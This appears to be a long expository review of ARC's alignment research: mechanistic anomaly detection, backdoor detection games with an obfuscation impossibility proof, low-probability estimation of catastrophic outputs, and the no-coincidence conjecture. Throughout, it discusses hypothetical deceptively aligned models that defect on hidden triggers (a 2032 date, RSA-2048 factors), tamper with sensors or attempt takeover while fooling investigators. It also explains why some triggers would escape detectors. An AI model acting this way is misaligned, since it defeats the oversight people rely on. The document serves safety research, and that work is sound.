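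A better test for primes halves the exponent repeatedly and looks for a number other than 1 and −1 whose square leaves remainder 1, which can't exist if $n$ is prime. For 561, $2^{280}$ leaves remainder 1 but $2^{140}$ leaves 67, so 561 isn't prime. Christiano knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient method could tell apart. But people used Fermat's test for many years before finding a better one, so gradient descent might also learn the weak test without giving developers any way to find the strong one.

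Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out tampering. That was high enough for ARC to keep working on it. If no efficient method can recognize tampering, MAD fails, no training loss can produce an honest reporter, and interpretability can't find the difference either. Developers might then have to make the sensors so secure that tampering is harder than doing the task. Christiano found it scary to rely on this, because the most capable AI systems would in a sense want to tamper and only the balance of physical power would stop them.

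Kumar suspected the approach was unfalsifiable, because a model that "knows" about tampering seems by definition to have a different reason for its prediction. Christiano replied that anyone could look for a case where a model intuitively knows the difference but no heuristic argument shows it. Researchers could also test a finished method on backdoors, where they know the right answer.

### The backdoor game

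A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and almost normally on other inputs. Similarly, a deceptively aligned model acts like a cooperative one except when something indicates that it is no longer in training. An attacker inserts the backdoor, whereas ordinary training produces the deceptive model, so *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's summary of its work on this subject, treats the training process as the attacker.

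Earlier researchers had used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient method can find by examining the model alone. ARC gave the defender an easier job, which is to look at one particular input as the model receives it and decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game about a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

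1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 50%, and has to say which.

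The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. The backdoor counts only if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

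Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. Attackers also have to choose $f$ before they see the trigger, since otherwise they could start with a function that already has a backdoor and remove it.

### Defence by learning

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension $d$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For a neural network it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

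$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To see why the defender loses when $\varepsilon$ is larger, suppose that only $d$ inputs ever occur and the class can produce every pattern of answers on them. The attacker starts with a random pattern and flips the answer at the trigger. The new function differs from the old one on a fraction $1/d$ of inputs, but it is also a random pattern, so the defender cannot detect the change.

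When $\varepsilon$ is small, the defender trains a fresh function on examples labelled by the suspect one. The defender uses so few examples that they probably include no input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The fresh function then predicts what the original would have output. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the majority vote differs from the suspect function's output. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each round can use about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

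This procedure can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't true. In a suitably chosen collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid backdoor. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. Christiano and colleagues had no natural example of a class that is defendable but not learnable.

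The researchers found a natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular answer that is 20 tests deep. A tree with 1,000 possible answers therefore needs 20 or more tests less than 0.1% of the time. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be that deep, so the defender only has to count the tests applied to an input.

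Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. But looking for rare events inside a function doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every part of the formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before seeing anything unusual.

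ARC concluded that the learning defence probably relies on a flaw in its analogy with deceptive alignment. Training would probably find and remove misbehaviour that occurred on much more than $1/d$ of the training inputs, so what remains should be rare enough to detect. But a deceptive model chooses when to defect by careful reasoning rather than at random, and a fresh model trained in the same way might be deceptive for the same reasons. ARC had more hope for mechanistic defences, but few examples of them.

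### Obfuscated circuits

The paper's negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against backdoors in these circuits, even when the backdoor changes the answer on only one input.

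The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program without changing what it does. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell which scrambled program came from which original. In 2021 cryptographers showed how to build an obfuscator whose security follows from well-studied assumptions.

The attacker starts with a function $C_K$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key $K$, and obfuscates it to get $f$. Once chance has picked the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key. This key gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger, where the right output still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. The proof compares three programs:

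| Program, before obfuscation | Answer at the trigger |
|---|---|
| Original, with the full key | $C_K(x^*)$ |
| Intermediate, with the punctured key | $C_K(x^*)$, written into the code |
| Backdoored, with the punctured key | $1 - C_K(x^*)$, written into the code |

The obfuscator hides the difference between the original and intermediate programs because they behave identically. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in one stored bit, and nobody can tell which value is correct without the full key. The defender therefore can't efficiently distinguish the original from the backdoored program. Someone with unlimited computing power could, because a change to a single input is far below the $1/d$ threshold.

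This is a serious obstacle for a worst-case method. It applies to every efficient way of analysing a finished network, including those that use heuristic explanations, because it assumes nothing about how the defender reads the weights. ARC thought that ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything so precise, but that a network might well be obfuscated in a looser sense, as most trained networks already are to the people who try to understand them.

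ARC replies that developers see more than the finished weights. Anyone with the full key can compute $C_K(x^*)$ and spot the backdoor at once, and developers can likewise observe every step of training. By 2026 ARC planned to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and to give that record to the program that analyses the model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the defender has no such record. But the plan works only if structure is easier to recognize when it first appears than later. In the proof, the key exists before the obfuscation begins, but gradient descent may not go through a stage where the structure is readable.

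### The status of the idea in 2026

When the Alignment Research Center laid out its plan in late 2022, it expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour has a given explanation. Experimenters have since tried simpler detectors on quirky language models like those that Mallen and colleagues used to test probes. Johnston and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that detectors could do very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

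The theory has advanced less. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The researcher couldn't explain how MAD would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but MAD had become an optional part of ARC's overall plan and was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to explain why models do well in training at all.

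In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave a similar reason for the delay, writing that the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations. In the comments, he described how ARC might manage without MAD for a while. Developers could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and this estimate should jump when a model tries to take over. The approach fails if the takeover would also fool the investigators. He wrote that developers would then have to return to asking what caused their observations.

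## 2024: estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines one output at a time. ARC's second use for heuristic explanations is low-probability estimation (LPE), which estimates how often a model would do something too rare to turn up in tests.

Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. If developers test it on a million random inputs, there is a 99.9% chance that they see no failure at all. In general, when each test fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is

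$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, developers need about $3/p$ tests, or three billion in this case. Measuring the failure rate to within 10% takes about $100/p$ tests, or 100 billion, because the typical error after $n$ tests, as a fraction of $p$, is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$.

Rare failures matter for a model with many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) points out that people may query a model billions of times a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure would happen daily. ARC worries more that the inputs will change after testing. A model that misbehaves only after a certain signal has a tiny failure rate in testing but a very high one once the signal arrives.

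### Lowering a probability without finding an example

Mark Xu set out the proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). He imagines an AI engineering assistant $M$ that reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A catastrophe detector $C$ outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Developers choose a distribution $D$ of project descriptions and want to know

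$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

ARC would estimate the probability of a catastrophic output from the weights of the model $M$ and the catastrophe detector $C$, then train $M$ to lower the estimate. Suppose $C$ flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. An analysis of $M$ might find a feature responsible for each direction, with each feature active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. That is too small to measure by testing, but easy to calculate once someone has found the features.

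The usual way to reduce such risks is adversarial training. A red team looks for inputs that make the model behave badly, and developers train the model to behave well on them. This does nothing about bad inputs the red team fails to find. Users may find them, especially if they search harder than the red team. A deceptive model may also behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

Xu suggests thinking of the red team as a distribution, because its process for finding inputs has some chance of producing a bad one. If that chance is one in a trillion, the red team will probably never succeed, but an estimator might still detect it. In an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton illustrated this with a model that internally checks whether it is 2032 yet and misbehaves if it concludes that it is. Testers could give it fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model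 would probably detect inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. With low probability estimation, testers could randomize the president's name and other details without needing to know which combination would convince the model, as long as some combination would.

Xu also thinks rough estimates would be enough to expose deception. Even a very careful deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. A benign model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The probability of a catastrophic action might be tiny for both models, but it should be much larger for the deceptive one.

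The full scheme, as the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it, trains two things against each other. One search changes $D$ to raise the probability of catastrophe, while training changes $M$ to lower it:

$$\min_M \max_D \; \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

This is adversarial training with distributions in place of single inputs.

### Why the detector has to be slow

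The proposal assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, that a useful model can exist without triggering the detector, and that running the detector on every output after training would cost too much.

The last assumption keeps the problem from being trivial. If a reliable detector were fast and cheap, developers could check each action beforehand and block the bad ones. They wouldn't need to know how often the model produces them, except in emergencies where blocking an action would itself be disastrous. LPE is for cases where people can recognize a catastrophe by investigating carefully, but investigating every action would take too long.

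Xu's default plan is to build the detector from a weaker AI that developers trust. It would have more time to think than $M$, and it could question $M$ about each part of an action, run experiments and flag whatever it didn't understand. *Competing with sampling* similarly suggests using a group of language models that deliberate together. But a slow detector makes estimation harder, because the estimator has to analyse $C$ and $M$ together, and a long investigation involves much more computation than a single run of $M$.

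Training could discourage a certain kind of tampering even if the detector catches it only one time in a trillion, because training could still lower that small probability. The plan fails if $M$ knows of a catastrophic action that the detector has *no* chance of catching. It also fails if the detector raises false alarms more often than a deceptive model slips up, since benign and deceptive models would then look alike. ARC hoped to deal with undetectable catastrophes through mechanistic anomaly detection, but gave this lower priority because it thought the estimation was more likely to fail.

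### Following a distribution through the layers

Xu's simplest estimator applies covariance propagation to activations layer by layer. ARC had already tried this method on arithmetic circuits. A second version describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. Only some features can be kept, and selecting them by how well they describe typical behaviour could easily drop one that matters only in a catastrophe.

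Xu considered the whole layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, and gave an example from Thomas Read to show why. Let $h$ be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 about equally often. The first layer of a network outputs $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer estimator can't model $h$, so it treats the first result as a coin toss. By the second layer it has no record of how that result was calculated, so it treats the new one as a separate coin toss and estimates a 50% chance of a match, when the true probability is 100%. To get the right answer, the estimator would have to detect that the two layers do the same calculation.

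Eric Neyman pointed out a different problem with modelling all the layers together. If the estimator allows combinations of activations that no input could produce, it may wrongly predict that the network's consistency checks will sometimes fail. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, it can't give a positive probability unless a catastrophic input exists, and often nobody can tell whether one does. Suppose a function with $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to output 0 on every input or 1 on exactly one, and telling these cases apart is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is $1/(2N)$, but this estimator would usually have to give 0. ARC concluded that estimates should come from summary facts, such as averages and covariances, that might not fit any possible distribution.

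There is also the general objection that accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program outputs 1 is at least NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. Xu answered with the example of logical formulas made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$", all of which must be true. A random assignment satisfies each clause of three different variables seven times in eight, so a natural estimate for a formula with $k$ clauses is $(7/8)^k$. For one formula with three clauses, this gives 67%, while the true figure is 62.5%. The estimate is exactly right on average for formulas chosen at random, but it can be badly wrong for one designed to be easily satisfied.

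A trained network resembles the designed formula because training selected its weights for a purpose. But training did this with limited computation, so ARC hopes that an estimator with a similar amount can use the same information. ARC wants estimates that are competitive with the model or its training process, and accepts that they may be inaccurate in other respects.

### Four ways to estimate a rare token

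In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, which was a model outputting one particular token (a word or piece of a word), such as "tree". They tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every token a score called a logit, and in these experiments it always output the token with the highest logit.

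Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, each of which picks the tokens in a sequence independently. For example, one produces strings of hexadecimal characters and another produces random Python tokens followed by a colon. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. An estimator could use only about as much computation as $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model, too few to expect even one appearance of the most common of these tokens. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

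For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, they measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate, so a token with probability $10^{-9}$ counts as much as one with probability $10^{-5}$. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

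Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution $Q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x) = t\}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=t\}$ is 1 if the model outputs the target token $t$ and 0 otherwise. A success on an input that is 100,000 times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$ counts as only 1/100,000 of a success. It is hard to choose a $Q$ that yields successes without concentrating on a few unrepresentative ones.

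**Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS)** changes the probability of each token separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much putting a given token in a given position would raise the target's logit, and averages these estimates over many inputs. It then makes helpful tokens more likely:

$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the average benefit of putting token $v$ in position $i$, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens.

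**Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS)** can also find tokens that raise the target's logit only in combination. It starts with one input and repeatedly proposes replacing a token, using gradients to find promising replacements. It accepts or rejects each proposal so that, in the long run, it visits each input in proportion to $D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit.

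The other two methods, both forms of activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations or logits to cases those inputs don't include.

**Gaussian logit difference**, used mainly as a baseline, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would reach zero.

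**Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD)** takes the activations just before the logits and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It splits each activation vector into a part $a$ along one direction chosen for the target token and a remainder $b$. Then it combines the $a$ from every input with the $b$ from every other, and estimates the probability as the fraction of combinations in which the target wins:

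$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ gives } t \text{ the highest logit}\big\}$$

Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ from 65,536 activation vectors gives $2^{32}$ combinations, as many as the inputs Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target output form a single interval, so a computer can sort the values and count those inside it instead of checking each combination. But the estimate is reliable only if $a$ and $b$ are close to independent, which removing correlations between them doesn't guarantee.

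The two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best. QLD came next, and the Gaussian method and ordinary sampling did worst. ITGIS tended to do better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where the effects of separate tokens are less likely to simply add together.

### The winners were the wrong kind of method

Importance sampling performed best, but ARC had higher hopes for the methods that extrapolate, because importance sampling can count only the bad inputs it finds. If it finds none, its estimate is zero. Training a model to lower the estimate is then a form of adversarial training, which has the same weakness.

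Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves only if a hash of its input begins with 64 zeros in binary. Anyone can calculate the hash of a given input, but for a good hash function there is no known way to find a suitable input much faster than trying about $2^{64}$ of them. Someone who sees this rule in the model can estimate the probability of misbehavior as $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. They can also remove the rule without finding an input that triggers it.

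QLD doesn't need to find a bad input, but it falls far short of that kind of understanding. When Hilton presented it, an audience member asked in what sense it looked inside the model at all, since it seemed to use only the logits. He agreed that the line was somewhat arbitrary and said the methods ARC hoped for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

The ranking turned out to depend on how one measures error. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and distributions but dropped the adjustment that Wu and Hilton had made before scoring, arguing that it requires true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

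Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method, which searches among activations instead of texts:

1. It fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and draws a population from it.
2. It scores each member by how far the target's logit is above or below the best of the others.
3. It discards the members with low scores and replaces them with copies of the rest, then moves the copies around without letting their scores fall below the current threshold.
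4. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the target token wins.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If half survive every time, thirty rounds are enough to reach a probability of about one in a billion.

With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic risk might well prefer overestimates, although training against false alarms could make the model less useful.

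These results are for small models, and some of the reference values are uncertain. For example, a token with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, which gives a typical error of about 48% in its estimated probability. Both QLD and the new method may count activations that no real text could produce. The new method also doesn't do quite what ARC wanted, because it analyses only the last step of the model and still relies on random sampling.

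Other recent work estimates rare behaviour in more realistic models, but it measures a different probability. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and use importance sampling to correct for the change. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly. The method is useful for measuring a known kind of harm, but it can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the prompts.

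### Whether the estimates could be good enough

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who also criticized mechanistic anomaly detection, thought ARC had little evidence that LPE would work at all. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) called Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's methods, since the one based on presuming independence had performed worse than importance sampling. To show how much remained to be solved, he proposed estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, would write a response of at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many ways that he couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If the model could also search the internet, the answer would depend on what it found.

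He also objected that an estimate can be no more accurate than the input distribution it assumes. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, it is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher. The correct probability depends on how people write prompts, which may not be possible to learn from the model's weights.

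ARC's usual reply is that an estimator needs only the information the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the estimator should find this in the weights; otherwise, the estimator doesn't need it. Matolcsi found this reasonable for a model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity, but he thought it abandoned more ordinary uses of an estimator. A model probably hasn't learned how often random prompts will make it behave strangely, so an estimator limited to what the model has learned couldn't give developers that frequency.

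He also had trouble with the idea of what a model or its training process "knows". After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as gradient descent about the chance of that ending. The idea is clearer for a scheming model that has its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear. But extracting that estimate is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he didn't see how tracking probabilities through the layers would help.

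LPE doesn't need a realistic distribution if developers only use the estimate as a quantity to lower in training. Matolcsi thought this use was promising, and that experiments with much simpler tools could be useful. However, the estimate would have to be reliable enough that training didn't just lower the estimate while leaving the actual risk in place. Someone would also have to describe distributions that include plausible triggers without knowing what the triggers are. Hilton suggested randomizing the details of a news story, which helps when testers have a rough idea of the trigger, as in the 2032 example.

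A scheming model could choose a signal that no such distribution makes likely. Matolcsi used an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The AI can easily check the factors when they appear, but guesses sampled from a distribution would be right less than once in $10^{300}$ tries. Even a perfect estimator would return a probability that low, and its effect on training would be too small to distinguish from noise.

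ARC acknowledges this problem. Xu wrote that the estimator would have to model future inputs as well as the AI does. Matolcsi reported that ARC expected to need either a more sophisticated kind of LPE or mechanistic anomaly detection, and he knew of no proposed solution. Hilton mentioned the possibility of describing a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash begins with many zeros", without being able to produce an example. A developer could likewise ask what the model would do if it were given the correct factors of RSA-2048. This would make the trigger common in the distribution, but the developer would first have to think of that condition, and the estimator would have to work with inputs that nobody can write down.

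By the time of his talk, Hilton accepted that searching for inputs still worked better than ARC's approach, which ARC hadn't shown to work on realistic transformers. A trained model contains a great deal of structure, which an estimator has to find before it can use it. ARC had therefore gone back to simple networks with random weights, which have much less structure to find, to see whether its approach could at least match random sampling on them.

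## 2025: whether explanations of neural networks exist and can be found

ARC's plans for trained networks depend on explaining a network's behavior in a form a computer can use. In 2025 ARC published a precise conjecture about whether such explanations exist. The same year David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued that ARC had no idea how to find them.

### Outrageous coincidences

The conjecture grew out of a principle stated by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), he asks why mathematicians feel sure of things nobody has proved. For example, they believe that the digits of π are evenly spread, although nobody can even rule out that they are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

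Gowers traces their confidence to what he calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would already have a visible effect in the first million digits.

Some coincidences do turn out to have reasons. One of his examples is

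$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

An arbitrary number has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming this close to a whole number. But advanced number theory shows that this one is the sum of $640320^3$, 744 and a series of tiny terms.

A reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, up to a given number, there tend to be slightly more primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, but as of 2025 they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

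Gowers limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and ARC extends it to neural networks. GPT-4 predicts text far better than a network with random weights. Luck can't explain this, so ARC expects to find a reason in the structure of GPT-4's weights.

### A conjecture about random circuits

Researchers disagreed about this intuition, and the principle was too vague to settle the argument. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman therefore presented a formal version that the center had worked out in 2023.

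It concerns reversible circuits, in which no gate turns two different inputs into the same output. A circuit $C$ takes and returns $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If a random circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that ends the same way. The chance that none of them does is about

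$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 20$, there are about a trillion such inputs, and about a million of them should produce an output ending in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is around one in $10^{455{,}000}$. Neyman suggests building random circuits from $n^2$ layers of three-bit gates. There are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits of this kind for $n = 20$, so not even one of them should have the property by chance.

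Some circuits have it anyway. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always some such structure, and that an efficient program can recognize it with the right hint. More precisely, there is a program $V$, the verifier, that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, and meets two conditions:

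1. For every circuit with property $P$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Neyman believes the advice probably needs to be only about as long as the description of the circuit, up to logarithmic factors.

ARC had tried simpler versions first. One, about random graphs with far too many triangles, turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason. Another was about circuits that output 1 on every input. In that version, a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs, so the statement had nothing to do with explanations.

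### Why this asks for less than a proof

Unlike a proof checker, which must never accept a false claim, $V$ may accept circuits that lack property $P$, provided that the circuits it accepts are rare. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ distinct cases then matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending in zeros, so the circuit has property $P$ with a probability of about $1/e$, or 37%. Perhaps nobody can prove which of these circuits have the property. But $V$ can accept them all because they leave their first $n$ bits unchanged, which hardly any random circuit does.

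If $V$ had to reject *every* circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, for example, that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists and ARC's researchers think this is false. In the discussion under Neyman's post, ARC's researchers explained why rejecting 99% of these circuits is much easier than rejecting all of them. Almost every long random string of bits has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a few don't. Similarly, almost every random circuit has a typical mix of gates, so $V$ can immediately accept any circuit with an odd mix as possibly structured.

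### Whether anyone can settle it

ARC thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that no efficient verifier meets both conditions. A commenter pointed out that an explicit list of troublesome circuits wouldn't be enough, because a proof that they all have the property would itself serve as advice for each of them. An indirect argument might still succeed, but *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response by an outside reader, notes that any refutation would also prove that P is different from NP. Nobody had proved that by late 2026, so the conjecture remained open.

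The evidence on the conjecture is thin. ARC examined small circuits with the property and found that the structure responsible was obvious, but this may not hold for large circuits. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and the reader who wrote the response also leans toward that view. Neyman wrote that a refutation might cause ARC to lose confidence that networks are explainable and to change direction, unless the conjecture was false only because of how it was worded.

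One commenter objected to the principle, citing Stephen Wolfram's view that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that establishes them. If a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no shorter explanation than running it. Hilton replied that such facts aren't surprising enough to count. For example, if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should come true 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should come true by chance and need no reason. The principle covers only coincidences that happen more often than this. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and expected any system of heuristic arguments to leave some surprising truths unexplained, much as Gödel showed that systems of proof leave some truths unproved.

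ARC ultimately cares about neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture for them in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that, for very wide networks, this depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies. If the function's average over normally distributed inputs is zero, correlations between outputs fade from layer to layer. The popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average. Two uncorrelated signals therefore come out of one layer with a correlation of $1/\pi$, about 0.32, which rises towards 1 in later layers. Tanh has an average of zero and gives the near independence they needed.

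Their version requires an explanation whenever none of the $2^n$ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives $n$ negative outputs. Taken literally, this property isn't rare enough. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving $n$ negative outputs, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property by luck, and a verifier that accepted all of those couldn't reject 99% of random networks. Considering only the first half of the outputs would make the property rare.

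Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a side on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, whereas if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

A proof of ARC's conjecture would show only that good advice exists. Finding that advice could still take exponential time, and ARC needs to find it using about as much compute as training takes.

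### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi found the no-coincidence principle dubious but somewhat plausible. The potential counterexample in mathematics that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed its explanation, and he called this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

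He worried more about facts that can't have an explanation inside a network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of the politics of 2008, and ultimately because of all the history before it. None of that history is in the weights, so for anyone studying GPT-2, it is a brute fact that the two words often appeared together in the training data. ARC calls such facts empirical regularities.

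If an explanation may contain brute facts, someone has to decide which ones to allow. For example, an explanation could take it as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely in tests when asked to, but that explanation would offer no protection against a model that behaves nicely in order to be deployed.

When Matolcsi left, ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line. A program would have a computation budget, set as a percentage of the computation used to train the model, and would first explain whatever was easiest and mattered most. With luck, it would explain any hidden deception before the budget ran out. Matolcsi called the choice of what to explain "capacity allocation" and thought nobody knew how to do it.

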